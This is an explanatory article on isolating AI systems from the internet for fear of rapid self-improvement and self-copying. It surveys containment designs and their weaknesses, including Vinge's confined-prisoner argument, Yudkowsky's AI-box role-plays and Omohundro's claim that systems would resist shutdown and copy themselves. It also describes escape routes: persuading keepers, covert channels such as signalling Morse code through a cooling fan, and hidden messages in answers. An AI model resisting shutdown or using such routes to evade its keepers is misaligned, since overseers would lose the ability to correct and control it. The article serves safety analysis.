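# Keeping AI systems off the internet for fear of rapid self-improvement

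## What it means to keep an AI system off the internet

Keeping an AI system off the internet means setting up the computers it runs on so that the system can neither fetch anything from the public network nor send anything to it. This is one form of AI containment, which means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, and which older texts call boxing or confinement. Developers have ordinary security reasons for doing it, such as protecting company secrets and keeping out malicious software. A more far-reaching reason is the fear that an AI system could start to improve itself, or to spread, faster than people could respond. Whether disconnection would protect against that has been a practical question since October 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that they were taking much of their testing and training offline.

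### The argument in premises

In its general form the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI system that is good at AI research may improve AI systems, and the improved systems may do the next round of the work, each round faster than the last.
2. An AI system may set up working copies of itself on machines that its developer does not control.
3. Either development could outrun people's ability to notice a fault and correct it.
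4. A connection to the internet makes one or both of these developments possible.
5. Developers should therefore disconnect the system.

Writers call the process in the first premise recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it accelerates until the AI far exceeds human ability. They call the copying in the second premise self-replication.

Copying and acceleration would defeat human correction in different ways. People correct a faulty AI system by switching it off or retraining it. Switching off the original achieves little if copies are running on strangers' machines. Acceleration is a problem even with a single system in a known location, because the system may have changed substantially since people tested it a month earlier.

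Self-copying and self-improvement can each happen without the other. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread widely without becoming more intelligent. An AI system could in principle help its developer build a better successor, which could help build a better one still, without any files leaving the building. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) discusses the two separately. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at a roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. Such a system might copy itself to internet-connected computers if it developed "basic AI drives", which are subgoals like self-preservation and acquiring resources that, on one theory, almost any main goal would produce. The paper treats recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of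 a very rapid rise in capability, and notes that experts disagree considerably about whether to expect such a rise. Because it is possible, the paper concludes that developers must monitor and control the system's ability to modify itself. They would need to do this inside the laboratory whether or not the system was connected to the internet.

The two fears are somewhat connected. A system with copies on many machines would have more computing power for research, and a more capable system would be better at finding a way out. But disconnecting a system may well address one fear while doing almost nothing about the other.

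Much also depends on what "possible" means in the fourth premise. If a connection is the only way copying or acceleration could happen, removing it removes the danger. If there are other ways, removing it only reduces the danger, and someone has to estimate by how much. A person who reads the fourth premise in this weaker sense can accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion, or accept it only for copying.

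The conclusion also doesn't specify how long the disconnection should last. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a temporary tool for testing and developing AI systems until they have other safety properties, such as reliably helping people find and fix the systems' faults.

### Weights, agents and reinforcement learning

To judge whether a network connection matters, it helps to know what would have to travel over it.

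A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training. To produce a reply, a computer uses these numbers to perform a long calculation on the user's text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as just files, which an operator must decrypt and deploy before the model is useful, and which a thief may take if the surrounding infrastructure is weak. The fear of copying is therefore that a large file will get out through some channel and reach a machine powerful enough to run it. Self-exfiltration means that the system moves its own weights out of its developer's control. Self-replication goes further and results in a working copy on another machine.

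A model's weights usually stay fixed while it answers questions, so it does not become more capable merely by running. Improvement requires a person or an AI system to train the model further or train a successor, which takes chips, data and code. A large developer may have all of these in its own data centres.

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model only produces text. A surrounding program finds the commands in that text, runs them on a computer and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next command, and this repeats until the task is finished. The model therefore has no internet connection of its own. What it can reach depends on the computer that runs the commands, which need not be the one that holds the model's weights. Developers commonly run the commands in a sandbox, a restricted computing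 environment that keeps programs from reaching anything outside it.

Internet access can also change during a task. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how this works for Codex, the company's coding agent, when it runs on OpenAI's servers. Setup scripts first run with full internet access to fetch whatever the task requires. Then the agent takes over, and internet access is off unless the customer has turned it on.

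In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it towards the behaviour that scores well. If the task is to find a fact on the web, the model makes many attempts, a program scores each answer, and the training software changes the weights slightly to make whatever led to good scores more likely. Some attempts will be odd, and a high score doesn't prove that the model got there in a way its developer would approve of. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, and it may be poor in the middle of training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in the company's research settings may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

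### Degrees of isolation

"Offline" covers several quite different arrangements, and people who argue about disconnection do not always have the same one in mind.

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, in which no cable or radio link joins the computers to any outside network. Data enters only when a person carries it in, such as on a disk, and leaves only when a person carries it out or reads it off a screen, so security depends partly on the staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would require stationing research teams at sites around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, a report on the technology site Lowyat.NET. Babcock and colleagues object that an air gap does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering by the AI system inside.

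Logical isolation leaves the machines physically on a network and relies on software settings to block the traffic. Much of its appeal is that engineers can still reach the computers from their desks. If all the settings are right, the AI system can't send anything to the internet or fetch anything from it, but a single wrong setting may let a lot of traffic through, possibly without anyone noticing. Anthropic has described cybersecurity tests in which Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, while a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew until additional monitoring revealed the connection.

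Any single setting can fail, so developers place several barriers one inside another. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, then virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the work from the real computer underneath), then network perimeters around the whole cluster of machines.

An allowlist permits connections to a short list of named destinations and blocks all others. Requests can go out to those destinations, and their responses can come in. Some entries serve the operators more than the AI system. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept connections from its training and testing environments for metrics, logging and authentication. Its isolation is therefore not an air gap. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos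 más avanzados* likewise reports OpenAI as saying that it needs certain connections to outside networks to run and monitor its experiments.

Other entries are there to help with the task. Codex customers can choose a ready-made list of about seventy domains from which programmers commonly download software components. The list includes GitHub and several public software libraries, where outsiders can publish their own material. Limiting an agent to these domains restricts which sites it can contact directly, but it may still read material there that the developer has not vetted.

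With an offline web copy, an agent browses a stored and indexed set of pages instead of live sites. It receives only what the copy contains and sends out at most a query to whoever runs the copy. If the copy sits inside an isolated cluster, even the query stays inside. An offline copy can then be stricter than an allowlist, so the order of strictness is only rough. OpenAI built such a copy for training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and code environments in this "offline world" of saved web material.

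OpenAI sells a related arrangement to organisations with strict rules on data, and OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes its limitations. Pages that require a login or depend heavily on scripts may be missing, and so may new or rarely visited ones. Any page may be older than its live version, and the search results may not include the date when OpenAI stored it. Stored text can still contain errors or malicious instructions that somebody planted before the copy was made.

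Read-only live access brings in current pages but blocks the kinds of request that normally submit or change something on a website. Codex customers can set this up by allowing three request types that ask for a page or for information about it, and blocking the types that post, replace or delete. Far less information goes out than comes in, but some always does, because every request carries some information to the site. The access is also read-only only if other people's websites follow the convention that asking for a page changes nothing. Developers sometimes add their own limits for such reasons. Anthropic, for example, restricts length on some of the tools its models use to fetch pages, to block unwanted actions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

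Full access removes these restrictions. An agent can read any public page, fill in forms, upload files and send messages, within the limits of its accounts and passwords. OpenAI names several risks, including leaked code or secrets, malware, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. These risks are reasons to restrict ordinary agents today, even if the agents cannot improve or copy themselves. Precautions against them are easily mistaken for precautions against an intelligence explosion.

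### Stages at which a developer can disconnect a system

A developer also has to decide when to keep a model offline, and the choice can change as the model moves from training to testing, use inside the company and public release. OpenAI groups training and testing together as research and requires a safety review before a model moves beyond that stage. The company says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access.

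In training, a model might be asked to find a train's departure time. A stored copy of an old timetable is enough, because the model is only learning how to search. OpenAI makes the same general claim about its offline world in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), saying that models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there.

Developers test a model to find out what it does, including under pressure or with some of its usual safeguards off. A tester who asks a model to fill in a government form can give it a practice copy so that no agency receives the result. This works as long as the copy behaves like the original and the model uses only the copy. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic's cutoff applies to testing and covers all internal evaluations.

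Use inside the company begins when employees give a model real work, such as reviewing a colleague's changes to a program. At this stage, a developer may combine several degrees of isolation. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own rules as of May 2026. Codex's web searches drew only on pages OpenAI had stored. The agent could connect to expected destinations, could not connect to certain others, and needed approval for unfamiliar ones. A second AI agent could approve requests it judged to be low-risk, without a person's involvement.

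The fear of rapid self-improvement applies most directly to this stage. If AI systems begin doing the research that produces better AI systems, the developer's own staff will be using them as tools on the developer's own computers. A rule that keeps training offline does not by itself limit that work.

After public release, customers partly decide whether an AI system can use the internet. When a customer asks Codex to repair a program on a laptop, for example, it may stop and ask for approval before running a command that requires the network, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes. Another customer may want this morning's news, which no stored copy can reliably supply. The developer can deny an agent all access to the web, but it must keep the model itself available online to serve customers over the internet. OpenAI identifies that requirement as what makes protecting weights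 different from protecting other valuable software.

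## 1965 to 2008: the fear of runaway self-improvement and the first calls for isolation

The idea that machines could improve machines at a growing pace is older than the internet. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the basic principles of computation, wrote that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the passage and then discusses Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. By 1959 Good had described a mechanism by which machines could outstrip people.

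### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. It argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would be better designers still, and so on. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

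Writers who quote the passage often leave out the condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat points out in a book excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good didn't expect people to know how to control such a machine, so they would have to ask it. They could presumably trust its answer if the machine was already docile, when they would need the answer least, but otherwise the answer would be worthless.

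The step from better designs to an explosion is also less certain than "unquestionably" implies. The machine by definition designs better than people do, but that doesn't mean its successor will improve on it by as large a margin or arrive any sooner. Improvements may get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, so a cleverer designer might only maintain the same rate of progress.

Good thought the gap between ordinary and superhuman machines was small. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, people would have little time to practise on machines of human ability.

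*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had already outlined a route to machines that improve on their own design. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but a small further increase in cost would reach "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. A selfish machine might not want to build its own replacement, so Good suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing.

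In 1962, Good wanted the machines to communicate, rather than be kept isolated, so that they could act as one, and he left it to them to work out how. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to confer, possibly by satellite, and connect themselves together. He saw connection as a safety measure because separate machines might come into conflict, and he thought it desirable to end up with a single machine under the control of the United Nations. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

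Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

### A growth model

Good gave no equation for the explosion. According to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), explicit models came later, from Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999. A very simple one fits on a line:

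dI/dt = k·I^p

Here, I is the capability of the AI systems doing the research, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and the constant k sets the pace at the start. The exponent p describes how much a gain in capability speeds up the search for the next. Each doubling of I multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p = 0.5, 2 if p = 1, and about 2.8 if p = 1.5.

If k is 0.5 per year and I starts at 1, the solution after t years is (1 + t/4)² for p = 0.5, e^(t/2) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² for p = 1.5.

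| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no finite value |

With p = 0.5, capability quadruples in four years, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, capability grows exponentially, doubling about every 17 months. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes about 14 months and each later one takes about 30% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly four years.

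The equation would stop holding before any real system became infinitely capable, because chips, electricity or experiments would run short. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did much to popularise the word "singularity" in discussions of AI, said in his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* that he meant a place where the rules profoundly change, and that nothing has to become infinite there.

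The fear of an explosion depends on whether p is above 1. If it is, people have less time to respond to each doubling than they had for the previous one, and eventually no human procedure is quick enough. If p is below 1, they have more time each round, though a large k could still make the first few years very uncomfortable before the pressure eased.

The early years provide very little information about p. After one year the three cases stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, which would be hard to tell apart with any realistic test of an AI system's capability. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* similarly describes its own model as "fully consistent" with the exponential trends of its day, even though the model ends in a singularity. In any case, Good and his early successors had no measured rates of AI-driven progress.

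The equation also assumes that every gain speeds up the research at once, whereas a developer has to train a new system before it can do any work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" for the length of one cycle of improvement. He shows that growth cannot run to infinity by a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If p stays at 1.5 but a new system takes over only once a year, capability reaches about 8.8 after four years, not far from the exponential case, and about 4,100 after eight. It grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite, a class of growth that Ord considers important and neglected. A rise of that size would still frighten the people in charge, but they would have a year between one system and the next in which to stop.

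### What a network connection would change

In this model, an internet connection mainly raises k. A connected system can read more and may be able to rent or steal extra hardware, so it improves faster at any given level of capability. Disconnecting it lowers k, and halving k makes everything in the table take twice as long. With p = 1.5, capability would run to infinity in year eight instead of year four. The four extra years could be valuable if people used them well, but disconnection would only delay the explosion. With p = 0.5, there is no explosion even if the system stays connected.

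An internet connection need not change the exponent p, because p depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and the research is equally hard inside and outside the laboratory.

Growth might accelerate, however, if a system obtains more hardware as it becomes more capable and the extra hardware speeds up its research. The two effects multiply, so their exponents add. If research ability alone gives an exponent of 0.8 and the growing stock of hardware contributes 0.4, the total is 1.2, and growth accelerates instead of slowing down. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* describes an economic model with this feature, in which several means of production together create a singularity that none of them could create separately. Disconnection would matter a great deal if the system had no other way to get hardware, but much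 less if its developer kept building data centres for it.

The researcher Anders Sandberg listed seven possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself: economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reproduces the list and argues that these limits are unlikely to be significant. Keeping a system offline restricts its access to outside information, hardware and bandwidth, so if the article is right, isolation would probably do little to slow self-improvement.

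### Vinge's argument that confinement is impractical

Some writers thought people could use a superhuman machine safely by confining it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) attributes this proposal to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler would build rules into such machines or confine them physically, so that people could examine and use their results. Vinge described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and rejected it.

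He asked his readers to imagine being confined to a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over a period of years, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters.

The weak point in this story is the people who read the advice. An air gap can stop a file from leaving over a cable, but Drexler's scheme requires someone to examine the results and act on them. The keepers would be safe if they never acted on the results, but then the machine would be useless to them.

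Vinge supports his conclusion only with the analogy, though, and it has gaps. A prisoner who thinks quickly still learns about the outside world only as fast as the masters reply. After thinking about one short message for ten years, the prisoner may have an excellent plan or just an elaborate guess, and can find out only by sending it and waiting, perhaps for another ten years. The masters can also restrict their questions to ones whose answers they know how to check. The analogy also depends on the prisoner wanting to be free, which is a natural assumption about a person confined to a house but needs a separate argument for a machine.

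Vinge called a merely fast mind "weak superhumanity" and considered it the mild case. He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at a million times human speed, those weeks would be tens of thousands of years for the machine. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would gain any human insight from running at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years. If he was right, a strongly superhuman machine might find ways to escape that its keepers could not have thought of in any amount of time.

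Vinge objected to built-in rules because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and human competition would favour the more dangerous version. The same reasoning applies to isolation. If an offline system is clearly less useful, a developer who keeps one offline falls behind rivals who leave theirs connected. Vinge believed that even governments "in deadly fear" of the outcome would not stop progress towards it, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

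He also suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Of the ways he listed to combine people and machines, the worldwide internet was developing fastest, and he thought it might bring about the singularity first. Isolating a single machine in a laboratory would not prevent superhuman intelligence from emerging this way.

### The AI-box role-plays

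Many people thought it was enough to answer Vinge that a person can always refuse to act on a machine's advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute, kept meeting people who were certain that nothing a machine typed could persuade them to release it, and in 2002 he offered to test their claim by playing the machine.

Yudkowsky announced the first two games in *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to an online mailing list. He played an AI confined to a computer, and the other player was the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They talked in a private text channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the March game, against Nathan Russell, and $20 in the July game, against David McFadzean. The players agreed beforehand on only two rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum.

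After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set of rules, which he said he had followed voluntarily in both. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words does not count. Gatekeepers may argue, refuse flatly or drop out of character, but they must keep talking. If a gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say the AI has provided one, and within the game the cure works.

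The game's rules also exclude some easier escapes. A real AI might persuade a night janitor who has a mobile phone to help it. It might also be given "input-only access" to the internet, roughly the read-only access that Codex customers can choose today. Yudkowsky considered this something a real AI "could obviously use to get loose", though it would not win the game.

Both of the 2002 gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) reports three further games, with stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

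Nobody outside the games knows what Yudkowsky said in them. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), he explained that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing themselves immune. This is a fair point about psychology, but the secrecy means nobody can check why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have heard an argument that would work on most people, or on hardly anyone. He has said only that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way".

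Five games prove very little. The gatekeepers were far from a random sample, and even if they had been one, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from roughly 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky played the AI every time. The first two gatekeepers moved in circles that took superhuman AI seriously, and the later three, by his account, were mostly curious. The money at stake was trivial compared with what a real gatekeeper would be guarding. On the other hand, Yudkowsky was only human and had a few hours, whereas a real system might have months and a whole staff to persuade. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They count against the claim he set out to test, that no one could ever talk a determined person round, but they can't be used to estimate how often a laboratory's own staff would give way.

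Later games haven't settled the question. Tuxedage reports further wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but found the original rules lacking and wrote new ones, so these results can't simply be added to those of the first five games. Containment designs after 2010 paid more attention to how much a single gatekeeper could see and decide.

### Omohundro's drives and the reply to them

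All of this assumes that the machine tries to get out. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that it probably would, whatever its makers had built it to do. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which he presented at a conference in 2008, starts from goals that look harmless. The paper introduced the idea of basic AI drives, which he expected any sufficiently advanced system to have "unless explicitly counteracted".

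Omohundro's example was a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this argument, although many adults had furiously disputed it.

Omohundro (2009) derives other drives in the same way in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation. A better algorithm would improve every future game the robot played, so it has a reason to improve itself. If someone changed its goal, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect that goal. He allows exceptions to goal protection, such as a system that adds a taste for retaliation to its goals to deter attackers. The robot also has a reason to acquire computing power, energy and materials, because they help with nearly any goal. He says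 it would even try to break into other machines and copy itself.

He also considered barriers, such as an operating system that denies a program access to its own code. If changing the code would serve the system's goals, he said, "it will treat any barriers as problems to solve". It might, for instance, build a second system to do the work. He thought it hopeless to stop such systems from improving themselves and wanted people to concentrate on giving them good goals. Like Vinge, he expected confinement to fail, but his reason was that a capable system would keep looking for a way past the barriers, even if it thought no faster than the people confining it.

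Much of the argument rests on a theorem in economics. An agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. To be safe from such exploitation, it has to behave as if it were maximising a single consistent measure of value. But the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent values, so a system could consistently prefer to stop whenever its operator told it to. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives other examples of goals that would limit a system's growth, such as using as few resources as possible. Omohundro allows for these cases with the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted", but he disputes that developers would get them by default.

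*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, gives a more basic reply. It argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power would therefore make it better at chess but would not lead it to consider the power switch. This seems right for ordinary chess programs, which long ago surpassed the best human players and do not resist being closed.

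But Responsible Intelligent Systems concedes that a system can be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes if its search space includes actions in the wider world. Its example is a military drone that has learned chess and kills its opponent. An agent that can run commands on a computer is closer to the drone than to the chess program, because those commands can start and stop programs, copy files and contact other machines. Whether it would use them to protect itself depends on what its training has led it to pursue, which Omohundro could not know in 2008. *AI prediction case study 5* classifies his claim as resting on philosophical argument and expert judgement, and at the time there was no system capable enough to test it on.

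## 2010 to 2017: designs for containment and what they cost

Vinge and Omohundro had argued in general terms that confinement would fail. After 2010 several researchers tried to design containers anyway, although no AI system was yet capable enough to test them. They had to decide what a container should block and what it should let through.

### A simulated world with no exit

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed the most complete containment. According to a blogger's report of his 2009 talk, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he expected AI to reach human level and beyond through simulated evolution inside a virtual world that people create and monitor. He thought this was the most plausible route and also the safest, because the intelligence explosion would happen inside the simulation. One of his rules was "no red pills", a reference to the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets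 people leave a simulated world.

In 2010, Chalmers argued that a perfect seal was either impossible or pointless. For the systems to be of any use or interest, people must at least observe them. Observation lets out information that affects the observers, who have the power to release the systems. Much of the hoped-for benefit would also come from giving the systems more access to the outside world. A system that knew about its observers could tell them which diseases it would cure once they connected it.

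In *The Singularity*, his reply to commentators, Chalmers defines AI++ as a system as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He thought such a system would find it easy to persuade people to let it out. It would not even need to talk to anyone, because if it had access to human texts, it could work out how people think and then behave in ways that would lead an onlooker to release it.

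The seal therefore has to keep information from getting in as well as out. Chalmers wanted the keepers to avoid communicating with the systems, tell them nothing about people, and even remove quirks of the simulation that might hint at a designer, though he suspected that AI++ would find some anyway. He thought confining a superintelligence that wanted to leave was almost certainly hopeless. But he thought it reasonable to hope that, for an initial period, people could observe human-level and somewhat more capable systems without giving up control.

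It would be much harder to withhold information from a modern language model than from the evolved creatures Chalmers had in mind. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, so the model already has the information he wanted to withhold, and disconnecting it from the internet afterwards does not remove that information.

Chalmers's design would help limit self-improvement as well as escape. The systems inside can run only as fast as the computer that hosts their world, and any successors they create have to share that computer, so they gain no extra hardware by becoming more capable. He also considered a version that needs less computing power because it runs the minds as programs separate from the simulated physics. Creatures in such a world could search all of it without finding their own brains, which would make it harder for them to improve themselves.

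He thought these limits might be welcome. If the systems had undesirable properties, the keepers could slow down the simulation while they worked on other systems. He was reluctant to switch it off, because that would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious. If the systems seemed helpful, the keepers could lower the barriers in steps, first allowing limited communication and later access to the physical world and the systems' own code.

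### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied what they called an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They allowed the system some output from the start and asked how to make that output safe. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a shorter version of the analysis.

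For the physical part of the design, Armstrong suggests keeping the AI in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, giving it no control over moving parts, and perhaps housing it in a concrete bunker with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. He trusts simple barriers more than complex ones because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". He believes a well-designed box would prevent every escape that doesn't rely on people.

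But the answers still reach people, who act on them. Armstrong cites Yudkowsky's role-plays and expects a superintelligent oracle to be far more persuasive than a human player. It might tailor its arguments to each keeper's weaknesses, or design a useful technology with a flaw that nobody can detect. Even without deception, it might become so important to the economy that people no longer dare to switch it off, and this danger grows as its answers improve.

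Armstrong argues that the box is still worth building, because closing the physical routes helps even if the others stay open, and because a safe oracle should be easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. Political and religious groups with opposed values would each want an autonomous AI to share theirs, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. He suggests that the oracle is many orders of magnitude easier to build because its builders don't have to describe a whole system of human values.

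This is a better argument about stating the goal than about achieving it. Armstrong himself points out that it would be hard to define "the AI", "the box" and "staying in" precisely enough for a machine. The definitions would have to let waste heat leave the box but not a laser beam that cuts through the wall. Groups that agree on what an oracle is may also ask it for very different things, and an accurate answer to a malicious question is still dangerous.

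Armstrong also proposes ways to catch an oracle that lies. People could ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of the answers. They must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it cannot tell which answers they will check. He says a thousand checks would give a pretty good estimate of its trustworthiness, however many questions people asked.

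Checking a random sample of an oracle's answers can show how honest it is on average. If a thousand sampled answers are all correct, people can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers are wrong. But an oracle with a hidden plan may need to lie only once. If it gives a million answers and one is false, a random sample of a thousand has a 0.1% chance of including the false one. The people relying on the oracle would do better to check every answer that would be disastrous if wrong, and accept the delay.

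Armstrong called his survey of these methods "a generally discouraging exercise". He concluded that developers should always use physical controls, but that these would not be enough. He still thought oracles were a safer direction for research than general AI. He expected the largest gains to come from controlling the oracle's motivations, partly because he thought people probably already had a good idea of how to confine it.

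### Restricting the answers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated confinement as a computer security problem. His *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) set out to formalise the problem Chalmers had raised and proposed a protocol for a more secure container. Chalmers noted in his reply that the problem had a forerunner in computer security, which Butler Lampson described in 1973. Lampson wanted to stop an untrusted program from passing its user's data to anyone else.

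Containment is difficult partly because a program may be able to signal through something that nobody designed for communication, which security specialists call a covert channel. Yampolskiy's IAI article *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code. A list of approved connections would not include the fan, so operators have to look for such channels as well as guard the obvious ones.

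Yampolskiy classified levels of intended communication between an AI and its keepers by how much information passes between them. Babcock and colleagues also credit him with developing the idea of "safe questions", and their 2017 guidelines describe one of his strictest arrangements, in which the AI answers a small number of yes/no questions and a secure process shuffles the answers before anybody sees them. The shuffling presumably prevents the AI from hiding a message in the order of its answers.

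Restricting an AI to a fixed list of answers limits how much information it can release. If it must choose one of 16 answers, each reply carries at most 4 bits, because 16 is 2⁴. A thousand replies release at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, provided that the AI can't also signal through its timing or some other covert channel.

This is far too little to carry a model's weights. A fairly small language model might have 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, or 14 billion bytes in total. Sending them through the channel would take 28 billion questions, or nearly 900 years at one question per second, and a large model would take far longer. A channel this narrow practically prevents the AI from copying its weights out through its answers, and the keepers can verify the limit by counting, without knowing the AI's intentions.

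Five hundred bytes could still hold a hidden message of about eighty English words. Armstrong suggests an oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would release about 200 bytes over the same thousand questions. He notes that the gain from narrower answers is partly illusory, because people who learn less from each answer have to ask more follow-up questions.

A single answer can also do harm without any hidden message. Suppose researchers list 16 possible changes to the training of their next model and ask a confined AI which one to try. It picks the change that will make the next model hardest to supervise. The answer contains only 4 bits of information, but the researchers then make the change themselves, using their own computers and internet access.

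Honest answers would pass through the same channel. If the AI's advice is good, a thousand such choices could speed up AI research considerably, and the resulting model could advise on how to build the next one. Restricting output can therefore block copying almost completely while still allowing recursive self-improvement, as long as people act on the advice.

The restriction gives some protection if people write the list. They can leave out any option whose consequences they couldn't accept, so the worst the AI can do is choose the worst remaining option. This protection disappears if the AI writes the options, and their text carries much more than 4 bits. People are also least able to judge the options on the hard problems for which they most want a superhuman adviser.

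Babcock and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that Yampolskiy's limits would prevent even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator into doing something dangerous. The limits make it very hard for the AI to argue with the operator, but they can't ensure that the operator will recognise a bad answer.

Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm while letting humanity benefit from superintelligence. In the IAI article, he hoped that it would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. He thought that nobody should ever release the AI, even with reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers doubted this because he thought that somebody would probably produce an unconfined AI beyond human level sooner or later, in which case it would be better for the first one to be benign.

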